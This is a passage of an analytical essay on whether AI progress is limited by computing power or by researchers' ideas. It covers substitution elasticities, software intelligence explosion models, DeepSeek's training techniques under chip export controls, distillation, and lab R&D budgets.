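# Is AI progress limited by computing power or by ideas? The evidence that could tell

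## Two accounts of what limits AI progress, and what each predicts

AI research turns two main inputs into better AI systems. One is cognitive labour, meaning the thinking, coding and judging done by researchers, engineers and, increasingly, AI systems. The other is computing power, or compute, measured in operations (FLOP) or hours of chip time. A researcher has an idea for a better training method, somebody writes the code, a cluster of chips runs the experiment, and the researcher reads the result and decides what to try next.

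Which of the two inputs limits progress has become a practical question because AI companies are automating one of them, the thinking. AISI's *Technical primer*, a November 2026 introduction from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes AI agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This automation could speed progress up a great deal if thinking is the scarce input, but if experiments are scarce, progress would soon reach a limit that only more chips could lift.

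AI progress is compute-bound if more cognitive labour would speed it up only slightly unless the compute for experiments also grew. It is idea-bound if more or better labour would speed it up greatly with the same chips. Both are matters of degree, and a company could easily be idea-bound this year and compute-bound once it has a hundred thousand AI engineers.

AI companies use their chips in three ways. Training compute goes into the final training run of a released model. Research compute goes into experiments, many of them small and many of them failures. Inference compute runs trained models, both for customers and as automated researchers inside the company. The dispute is mainly about research compute, but the other two also matter. Inference compute matters because automating research turns it into cognitive labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence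 Explosion?*, model the number of automated researchers a company can run as the quality of its algorithms times its inference compute, divided by the compute needed to run one copy, so better algorithms yield more researchers from the same hardware. Training compute matters because it sets the scale at which a new method eventually has to work.

The two accounts disagree about what drives better software, which here means everything that improves AI systems other than additional compute: training algorithms, data, fine-tuning, and the scaffolding of tools and prompts around a model. The most measurable part is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes in its simulations that half of recent AI progress came from using more compute and half from better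 software. Forethought is a research organisation that has argued at length for taking fast AI progress seriously.

### The software account and the science account

In the software account, AI research resembles ordinary programming. A programmer sees within minutes whether a change works, machine time costs little compared with a salary, and output depends on how many good programmers a company has. People who expect AI research to work this way accept that it needs experiments, but they argue that abundant skilled labour would get far more out of each chip-hour. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists several ways to do this, including smaller experiments, better designs, early stopping once a result is clear, and optimisation of every layer of the software that runs on the chips.

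Proponents of this account also argue that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If a new method halves the compute needed for a model of a given ability, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability with the same chips. Small runs can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4, its 2023 model, from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this example to argue that AI researchers might skip many big experiments. And some improvements, such as better prompts and scaffolding, hardly need any training runs. On this account, researchers can improve AI in several ways and need only one that a chip shortage does not block.

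The science account likens AI research to laboratory work, where hypotheses are easy to come up with but tests are slow and expensive. Forethought, which argues against this account, states it fairly: "You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." On this account, past a certain point it makes no difference how many AI researchers are coding up experiments, because the chips can run only so many. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* says the most important fact about the automation of AI research is that labs are constrained by computing power for experiments, not by a lack of researchers.

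Other sciences offer some early evidence of what happens when AI speeds up thinking more than testing. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, covers a 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the lab. According to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, the 637 American and British researchers surveyed reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, and nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. This is roughly what the science account predicts, although the figures are self-reported and the backlog may consist mostly of poor hypotheses. The analogy is also imperfect, because better AI software reduces the computing power that AI experiments need, whereas better biology software does not make cells divide faster.

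People who hold the science account give two answers to this. The first is that ideas get harder to find. A lab can eliminate the waste in its experiments only once, and after that each further improvement takes more experiments than the last. The second is that a lab may learn little about next year's models from low-compute runs on models with last year's ability. On this view, it needs near-frontier experiments, which run at close to the scale of the largest current models. Gains in algorithmic efficiency don't let it run more of these, because it uses the same gains to make its largest models more capable, and the experiments have to keep up.

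Forethought replies that the near-frontier argument predicts a slowdown that didn't happen. Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This seems a good reply to the view that only near-frontier experiments matter. It is weaker against a more moderate sceptic, because the number of researchers rose over the same decade and may have compensated for the fall in experiments. Some of the decade's gains may also have come from scale-dependent innovations, methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, and researchers could hardly have found those without ever larger runs.

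### Too few hands, or too few good ideas

The term "idea-bound" covers two shortages. A lab may have too few people to code its experiments, so promising ones wait while chips sit idle or run badly written jobs. Or it may have too few good ideas and too little research taste, which is skill in choosing which experiments are worth running. In that case, the chips can run constantly and still produce little.

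Suppose a lab runs 100 experiments a month and 2 of them lead to a lasting improvement. If its chips are idle half the time because the code for more experiments hasn't been written, AI programmers could raise the count to 200 experiments and 4 improvements. The chips would then be fully used, and more programmers would help only to the extent that they reduced the computing each experiment needs. Now suppose the original 100 experiments already keep the chips fully used. Extra programmers would do little, but a researcher whose proposals succeed twice as often would still raise the improvements from 2 to 4 on the same chips, and one whose proposals succeed ten times as often would raise them to 20. Fully used chips are therefore weak evidence that computing power limits a lab's progress, because a lab with enough programmers to keep its chips busy may still lack researchers who can choose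 better experiments.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) centers on the distinction between automating coding and automating research taste. In the model, automating coding lets a project implement experiments faster, while automating taste makes it better at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Coding automation matters less as the project runs short of research compute. The fastest accelerations in the simulations usually come from taste alone, and happen when the taste of AI systems improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

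As of late 2026, AI agents seem better at implementing research ideas than at coming up with them. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, note that AI can already do software engineering relevant to AI research and can optimise a metric that somebody else has defined. They then tested whether recent frontier models could discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. This is an early result based on only one technique. If it holds more widely, today's automation mostly relieves the shortage of engineering labour, so a disappointing effect on overall progress would not show what better ideas could achieve.

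Taste may also depend on compute. Researchers acquire it largely by watching experiments succeed and fail, and it becomes outdated as methods change. A lab with few chips may therefore be slow to learn which ideas are good, and an AI system that reasons brilliantly about experiments it has never seen run could still end up with outdated judgement.

### A formula for replacing one input with another

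Economists have a standard formula for inputs that can partly replace one another, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Both Whitfill and Wu and Forethought apply it to AI research. In its compact form it reads:

Y = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is research output, the amount of effective research the lab does per month or year. K is research compute, and L is cognitive labour, both human and AI. γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute, and 1 − γ is the weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input can replace the other, and ρ is a function of σ used to keep the formula short.

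When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and adding labour alone can raise output without limit. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the stock of compute sets a ceiling on output, however much labour the lab adds. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. Output then has no ceiling, but adding labour alone brings diminishing returns.

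As a worked example, set today's compute and labour both to 1, give them equal weights (γ = 0.5), hold compute fixed and multiply the labour by ten. For σ = 0.7, ρ is about −0.43. Ten to the power −0.43 is 0.37, the average of 0.37 and 1 is 0.69, and 0.69 to the power 1/ρ, or −2.33, is 2.4. Ten times the labour yields 2.4 times the output. The same steps for other values give:

| Labour multiplied by | Output at σ = 0.7 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
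|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 32 | 266 |
| any amount | never above 5 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Economists have estimated a value of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, while Whitfill and Wu's estimates for AI labs are above or below 1, depending on the method.

When labour doubles, the outputs in the table differ by about 6 percent, which nobody could detect in something as noisy as AI progress. They differ by less than a factor of two when labour grows tenfold, and by a factor of about 60 when it grows a thousandfold. The historical evidence mostly covers small increases, but automation would bring large ones. Forethought points out that economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, and that nobody has tested the formula over several orders of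 magnitude. The estimates also cover only increases in the number of workers, not in how smart they are or how fast they think. Forethought raises these points against the sceptics, but they also apply to confident forecasts of runaway progress that rely on the same formula.

Even if the inputs are complements, the ceiling on output could be low or very high, because it rises steeply as σ approaches 1. With equal weights, it is 5 times today's output at σ = 0.7, about 32 times at 0.83 and over 1,000 times at 0.91. Forethought estimates σ from how high it thinks the ceiling is. It argues that an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could surely speed up software progress more than tenfold on today's chips, and probably more than thirtyfold, so σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This estimate rests on an intuition about a situation nobody has observed, and Forethought grants that a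 sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

### What compute is worth today, and whether labour can replace it

People often confuse how much a little more compute would raise output today with how far labour could replace compute. In the formula, γ determines the first and σ alone determines the second. At the starting point of the worked example, 1 percent more compute raises output by γ percent, whatever the value of σ.

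Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". The guess implies that compute is very valuable at present, but it isn't strong support for the science account, because it fits very different values of σ. If γ is chosen to match the guess exactly in each case, a thousand times the labour on the existing chips would produce about 1.7 times the output with σ at 0.7, 8 times with σ at 1, and about 200 times with σ at 2.

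Spending patterns raise the same difficulty. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. Assuming competitive markets, they infer that 1 percent more research compute raises research output by about 0.67 percent. But a company can spend heavily on chips either because labour cannot replace them or because chips are currently the cheaper way to get something that labour could also provide.

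### When progress would feed on itself

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software alone, with hardware fixed. Whether one could happen depends on σ and on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The usual measure of how quickly they do is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

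Forethought explains r with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers. Each researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need 3 months to write the next 6 papers, the four researchers then running need 4.5 months to write the next 18, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes 1.5 months, the third takes a little over 1, and infinitely many doublings fit within 8 months, though real systems would hit physical limits long before that. The dividing line is r = 1, where each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before.

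The toy model leaves out experiments. Whitfill and Wu put them back by writing the improvement of algorithm quality, A, over time as:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × Y^λ

Here Y is the research output of the CES formula and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ captures how past progress affects the next step, and a value below 1 means that each further proportional gain is harder to find. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. In these terms r equals λ/(1 − φ). Once AI has fully automated research, L grows in step with A, since better algorithms let the same chips run more copies. The condition for an explosion then depends on σ:

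- If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as in the toy model.
- If σ is exactly 1, r times the labour weight (1 − γ) must exceed 1. With a compute weight of two-thirds, r must exceed 3, and Ho and Whitfill find that their central estimates all fall short of that.
- If σ is below 1, the ceiling on Y means that φ itself must exceed 1, so that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because progress would then explode even with a fixed human staff.

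The estimates of r cover years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from added compute. Forethought lowers its best guess from roughly 1–4 to roughly 0.5–2 when it holds hardware fixed, a range that still includes the threshold of 1. Long training runs also slow progress, since each new generation of models can take months to train, though more efficient methods could reduce that time.

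Progress could still be fast if the condition for an explosion isn't met. If σ is only a little below 1, research could run many times faster than today before it neared the ceiling. Forethought expects compute to become a limit only late, and treats all values of σ from 0.83 to 1 as much alike until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems to understate how much σ matters before then. With equal weights and a thousand times the labour, the formula gives about 10 times today's output at σ = 0.83 and 32 times at σ = 1. Forethought put the odds of an explosion at 10–40 percent, defining one as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) within a year and without more hardware.

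### What to look for

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on a workshop of experts, traces the participants' disagreements to assumptions that new evidence could help test. Several kinds of evidence now exist, and the two accounts make different predictions about each. "Uplift" here means the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's or engineer's output.

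| Evidence | Science account (compute-bound) | Software account (idea-bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Labs short of chips, such as China's DeepSeek | They fall behind in methods as well as in model size | With strong staff, they keep up in methods |
| Research budgets, when experiments get cheaper relative to pay | Experiments take a smaller share of spending | Experiments take a larger share |
| Origins of past efficiency gains | Mostly scale-dependent innovations that needed large runs | Mostly methods that small runs could reveal |
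| The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in training a small model quickly | Extra labour pays off well there, but the gains carry over poorly to large models | Extra labour pays off, and the gains carry over |
| AI coding tools | Large uplift in coding, little change in overall progress | Overall progress rises if hands were scarce, and waits for better AI taste if ideas were |
| A lab that speeds up, as Anthropic did in 2026 | The speed-up tracks research compute | The speed-up outruns research compute |
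| What researchers say they lack | Chips for experiments | Skilled colleagues, or ideas worth testing |

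## DeepSeek and other labs short of chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The controls resemble a natural experiment because they reduced China's compute but left its cognitive labour, a large pool of able AI researchers, much as it was. The question is whether Chinese labs have fallen behind in methods, as the science account predicts, or only in the size of their models.

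DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of a hedge fund, is the usual test case. Its V3 model of December 2024 performed about as well as leading American models after an unusually cheap training run. People often cite it as proof that good ideas can replace chips.

The export controls were not a clean experiment, because they neither cut DeepSeek's chips by a known amount nor kept it from learning from its American rivals. Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate in *No Red Flags* (2026) that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China despite the restrictions. That is close to the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, though many Chinese companies share those chips. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how short of chips it was. Focusing on DeepSeek also introduces selection bias, because it became famous by succeeding, and many other labs with few chips did not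 succeed.

### What the final run of DeepSeek-V3 took

According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Nvidia made the H800 for China under the early export rules, with the same arithmetic speed as its standard H100 but slower links between chips. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million of those chip-hours. Extending the model to longer documents took 119,000, and post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and reason, took 5,000. The report assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which brings the total to $5.576 million.

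As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token (a word or piece of a word) for each parameter the model uses on that token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have done about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in the same hours, so they ran at roughly 35 percent of their peak, which is believable for a large run.

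Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, is the natural comparison, because Meta also published its model and its training figures. The chip-hours for Llama come from Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
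| Operations | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.5 |
| Chip-hours | 2.8 million | 30.8 million | 11 |

DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed every other open model of the time, so it got a better model with about an eleventh of the compute. Some of that reduction was to be expected, since the compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold a year. Nearly all of the difference in operations comes from the difference shown in the first row of the table.

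### How the techniques saved compute

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses all of its parameters for every token. V3 is a mixture of experts. In most of its layers, DeepSeek split the part that holds most of the parameters into many small networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, while a shared part processes every token. The model can therefore store a great deal while using only about 5.5 percent of its parameters for each token.

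Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. The other experts then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle while the busy ones finish. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a simpler correction, which adds a number to each expert's score. That number is lowered slightly whenever the expert has received too many tokens and raised when it has received too few. It affects which experts receive a token, but not how much weight their outputs get.

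Spreading experts across many machines also slows training, because tokens have to travel between machines. DeepSeek found that this communication took about as long as the computation itself, so the chips would have been idle roughly half the time if nothing were done. Its engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which pairs one batch of text moving forward through the model with another moving back. While the chips compute for one batch, they exchange data for the other. The engineers also restricted each token to experts on at most four machines and wrote their own code for moving the data.

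V3 also does most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so software has to rescale the values to fit. When values are rescaled together, one outlier can push all the others towards zero. DeepSeek rescales them in small groups, so an outlier affects only its own group. It also accumulates long sums at higher precision and keeps the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits.

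Two other techniques did less to reduce the cost of training. Latent attention compresses the record the model keeps of the text so far, which mainly saves memory when people use the model. Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict tokens beyond the next one, so that it learns more from each passage.

In the table, V3 and Llama got about the same number of operations out of each chip-hour. This suggests that the 8-bit arithmetic and DualPipe mostly made up for the slow links and the overhead of a mixture of experts, while the mixture of experts itself provided the elevenfold saving. That idea was years old by 2024. DeepSeek's contribution was to make it work well at this size on second-rate hardware. Doing so took a lot of skilled engineering, so labour replaced compute, as the software account predicts.

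DeepSeek still needed experiments. Before using 8-bit numbers in V3, it tested them against 16-bit numbers on two smaller models, training for about a trillion tokens. The larger test model resembled V3's predecessor, V2, which uses 21 billion parameters per token. By the same rule of thumb, checking this one technique on the larger model, which meant training both versions, took about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, or 8 percent of the final run. Josephson argues that DeepSeek's most valuable methods were scale-dependent, and that chip restrictions therefore make such methods harder to discover. That may be right, but Josephson's team did not test a full mixture of experts, the technique that mattered most, in its own experiments, so that part of the argument relies on a reading of the literature.

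### The gap in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek's next generation of models, which came in two sizes. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to about 9.7 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, three times as many as V3. V4-Flash uses only 13 billion parameters per token and took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter fewer than V3. But in DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4-Flash beat that of V3.2, an improved successor to V3, on most benchmarks.

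Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites a trend of four- to fivefold annual growth in the training compute of frontier models, though there is little data after early 2025. If the trend continued, the compute used in frontier training runs grew at least sixfold between V3 and V4, which is more than DeepSeek's grew.

It is much less clear that Chinese labs lost ground in ability. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best models by three to six months on reasoning. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that Chinese models scored 6 percent below American ones in June 2026, compared with an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 percent, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These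 percentages can't be converted into months or compute, and a lab can tune its models to well-known benchmarks. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a lab short of chips must fall steadily further behind.

DeepSeek's methods also kept developing. When V4-Pro works with a million tokens of text, it needs 27 percent of the operations per token that V3.2 needed and a tenth of the memory to store its record of the text. DeepSeek also adopted hyper-connections, an idea from other researchers that widens the channel carrying information from layer to layer. It found that training often became unstable when many such layers were stacked, and solved this by constraining the mixing between channels so that the mixing could not amplify the signal. The evidence on methods favours the software account as far as outsiders can judge, but the leading American labs publish too little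 about their own methods for a proper comparison.

### What the price of the final run leaves out

The $5.576 million for V3 covers only the final training run. DeepSeek leaves out what it spent on earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data, which are the costs that matter for deciding whether experiments are the bottleneck.

DeepSeek has not published its research compute, but two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu), had to disclose theirs when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares these disclosures with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Epoch AI converted the operations used to train each released model into dollars, using assumed ranges for chip prices and for how efficiently the chips ran, then divided the result by total spending on R&D compute.

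| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

If DeepSeek had similar proportions and V3 was its only final run of the period, its R&D compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. This is only an illustration of how far the famous figure may understate the cost of getting to V3.

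These are shares of spending, and experiments probably made up a smaller share of computing operations, because they tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs when jobs fail or wait for one another. The MiniMax figure is also uncertain. About 40 percent of its estimated final-run spending went on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model family, the final-run share falls to about 12 percent.

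Even so, all three developers spent most of their R&D compute on something other than final runs, mainly exploration. This weakens the argument that V3 shows a lab can get by with few experiments. On the other hand, OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times Z.ai's, and in June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which models carry out programming tasks on their own. Z.ai's budget may have grown a lot by then, but if only experiments mattered, a lab that started so far behind would probably not have topped any ranking.

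### Borrowed ideas and borrowed answers

A likely reason Z.ai could do this is that followers need fewer experiments. The lab in the earlier example ran 100 experiments a month to find 2 improvements. A rival that learns which 2 worked can skip the other 98. It can learn this from papers or departing employees, by studying the finished model, or by seeing that something is possible. OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 that a model could reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek had a comparable model within months.

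If followers can skip experiments in this way, they should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. Epoch AI checked this prediction against its three developers. MiniMax fits it and Z.ai doesn't, but three developers are too few to settle the question.

The formula from the previous section gives another reason to think that copying matters a great deal. Suppose a Chinese lab has the same staff as an American one but a twenty-fifth of the research compute, and give the two inputs equal weights. Its research output would be 12 percent of the American lab's with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7, 20 percent with σ at 1, and 36 percent with σ at 2. Even at 36 percent of its rival's speed, a lab would fall behind by well over half a year every year. Chinese labs have stayed only months behind, so either compute has a much lower weight than this or they get much of their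 progress from outside their own research. The small gap poses the same problem whether compute or ideas limit progress, and copying resolves it in either case.

American developers also borrow from Chinese labs. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that they now build products on Chinese open models.

Distillation is a more direct form of borrowing. A developer collects the answers of a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one on them. The weaker model gains some of the benefit of the compute and experiments that went into the teacher, so the lab is in effect using somebody else's chips. This can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute.

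For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, published by AsiaOne in November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it repeatedly.

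It is disputed how much of the catch-up distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an obvious interest in their answer. Distillation could well explain a good part of the benchmark scores, but not DualPipe, the 8-bit training or the balanced experts, because a lab can't learn from a model's answers how its developer scheduled the chips. Distillation also does little to help a lab overtake the model it learns from.

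### What DeepSeek's founder says about chips

DeepSeek's founder and head, Liang Wenfeng, blames a shortage of compute for China's lag behind the US in AI. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he told investors in 2026, according to meeting minutes quoted by Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that he put the Chinese industry 6 to 18 months behind. That is much more pessimistic than DeepSeek's own estimate for V4.

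A longer record of the meeting leaked in July 2026, and the Chinese outlet Jiemian published extracts in *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg had not verified the leaked text, but people familiar with the matter said DeepSeek paused a new fundraising round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks. That suggests the record was at least close to what he said.

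In these extracts Liang makes two claims about compute. The first is that DeepSeek believes in larger models and only a lack of compute stops it from building them. This claim is about training compute, and it could be true of a lab whose research was limited only by ideas. The second claim bears directly on the dispute. Liang, who manages researchers under a compute shortage, says Chinese researchers are as clever as those who went abroad, but their skills develop more slowly because they have less compute and so fewer chances to run experiments. On his view, the gap in compute causes the gap in talent, through the same mechanism that may make research taste depend on chips.

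Liang was asking investors for money at the time, so it suited him to describe a shortage that money could fix. His remarks also include an example of labour replacing other resources. DeepSeek cannot afford as much high-quality human-labelled data as American labs buy, so about half of its core researchers spend their time labelling data.

### Labs with chips to spare

Some labs have used far more computing power than DeepSeek without gaining a lasting lead. Llama 3.1 405B took more than eleven times as many operations to train as V3, yet V3 outperformed it within five months. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. By outside estimates, it took several times 10^26 operations to train, on the order of a hundred times as many as V3, but its lead over rivals was narrow and short.

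Chip ownership doesn't match model quality very well either. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Meta owned the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s, though much of that ran its advertising and social feeds. OpenAI had about 1.7 million and Anthropic probably a little over 1 million, yet by May 2026 these two led and Meta was spending heavily to catch up. xAI, with 600,000 to 700,000, agreed in 2026 to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Anthropic needed chips for serving customers as well as for research, so the deal isn't clear evidence about research, but xAI evidently didn't have a better use for the chips it rented out.

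These cases refute the view that compute is enough. They are weaker evidence against the science account, because if chips and good researchers are complements, a lab with too few of either should waste some of the other. A company with chips to spare also has less reason to economise on them, so an expensive final run may be a choice rather than a sign of poor ideas.

### A more telling result

DeepSeek's record shows that skilled people can save a great deal of training compute, and that a lab with far fewer chips than its rivals can produce first-rate methods. This contradicts the strict version of the science account, in which methods come only from labs with the most compute. But DeepSeek made its improvements while other labs spent resources finding out which directions were worth pursuing, so its record provides little evidence of how fast a lab could advance on few chips with nobody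 to follow.

The evidence would be stronger if a lab short of chips introduced something as important as reasoning models months before any lab with more chips, and published its total research compute along with the cost of the final run. Copying and distillation could not explain that, because there would have been nothing to copy. GLM-5.2's lead in agentic coding is the closest case so far, but it was one lab's lead on one ranking, out of many labs and many rankings, and American models could already do agentic coding.

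An end to DeepSeek's chip shortage would also provide evidence. Liang has told investors that he expects Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes plans to use them for the next generation of models. If DeepSeek then produced new methods much faster with roughly the same staff, that would support the science account considerably. The first results may mislead, though, because the new chips may initially take up more of DeepSeek's labour than they free. Chinese chips have coped well with running models but struggled with training them, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026), and *The Huawei-DeepSeek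 Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes how DeepSeek's engineers have been adapting their software to Huawei's hardware.

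## Headcount, pay and computing power at the leading labs

DeepSeek is a single lab, and it could learn from its rivals. The budgets of several leading labs over a decade provide another kind of evidence. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that time. If compute can do some of the work of people, labs should have bought enough extra compute for its share of research spending to grow. If compute and people are useful only in fixed proportions, that share should have shrunk, because labs would have had no reason to buy more compute per person as it got cheaper.

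Whitfill and Wu used this reasoning to make the first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, for AI labs. They got two contradictory answers, depending on whether they counted compute itself or the number of large experiments it could support.

### From budgets to an elasticity

The method assumes that a lab gets its research as cheaply as it can. Such a lab adjusts its mix of inputs until the last dollar spent on chips adds as much research as the last dollar spent on staff. In the CES formula, one more unit of compute adds γ/(1 − γ) × (K/L)^(−1/σ) times as much research as one more worker. Setting this equal to the ratio of their prices and taking logarithms gives a straight line:

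ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Here K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is pay and p is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of the line is σ, so anyone with data on these four quantities for enough labs and years can estimate σ with an ordinary regression.

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while pay stays the same. With σ at 0.7, the lab buys five times as much compute per employee, and its compute bill per employee falls by half. With σ at 2, it buys 100 times as much, and the bill rises tenfold.

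Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 lab-years. They gave each lab its own constant, so that lasting differences between labs would not affect the slope, and assumed that AI systems did none of the research in those years. The estimated slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. Even with the larger standard error, the estimate is clearly above 1, which would make compute and labour good substitutes.

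### Counting experiments instead of operations

The baseline treats a unit of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the models a lab is working on. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. They define this number as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant, x, that reflects how well small experiments stand in for large ones. If a lab can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the full size as from a full-size run, x is 1,000.

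This version adds the logarithm of training compute to the regression. The slope on relative prices drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity can't be negative, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the elasticity between cars and wheels. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the lab could also run more near-frontier experiments.

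A hypothetical example shows how the same budget can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth, pay and headcount stay the same, and the largest training run grows a hundredfold. A near-frontier experiment now needs 100 times as much compute, so it costs ten times as much. The lab keeps running the same number of these experiments, so it buys 100 times as much compute. σ is therefore 2 when calculated from compute, because the lab bought 100 times as much after a tenfold fall in price, but 0 when calculated from experiments, because the lab ran the same number after a tenfold rise in price.

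The disagreement is therefore about why labs bought so much compute. They may have bought it because it was cheap compared with people, or because larger models required it. The regressions also treat x as constant. If labs have become better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, the price of a useful experiment rose less than the experiments version assumes, and may have fallen.

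### Weak data

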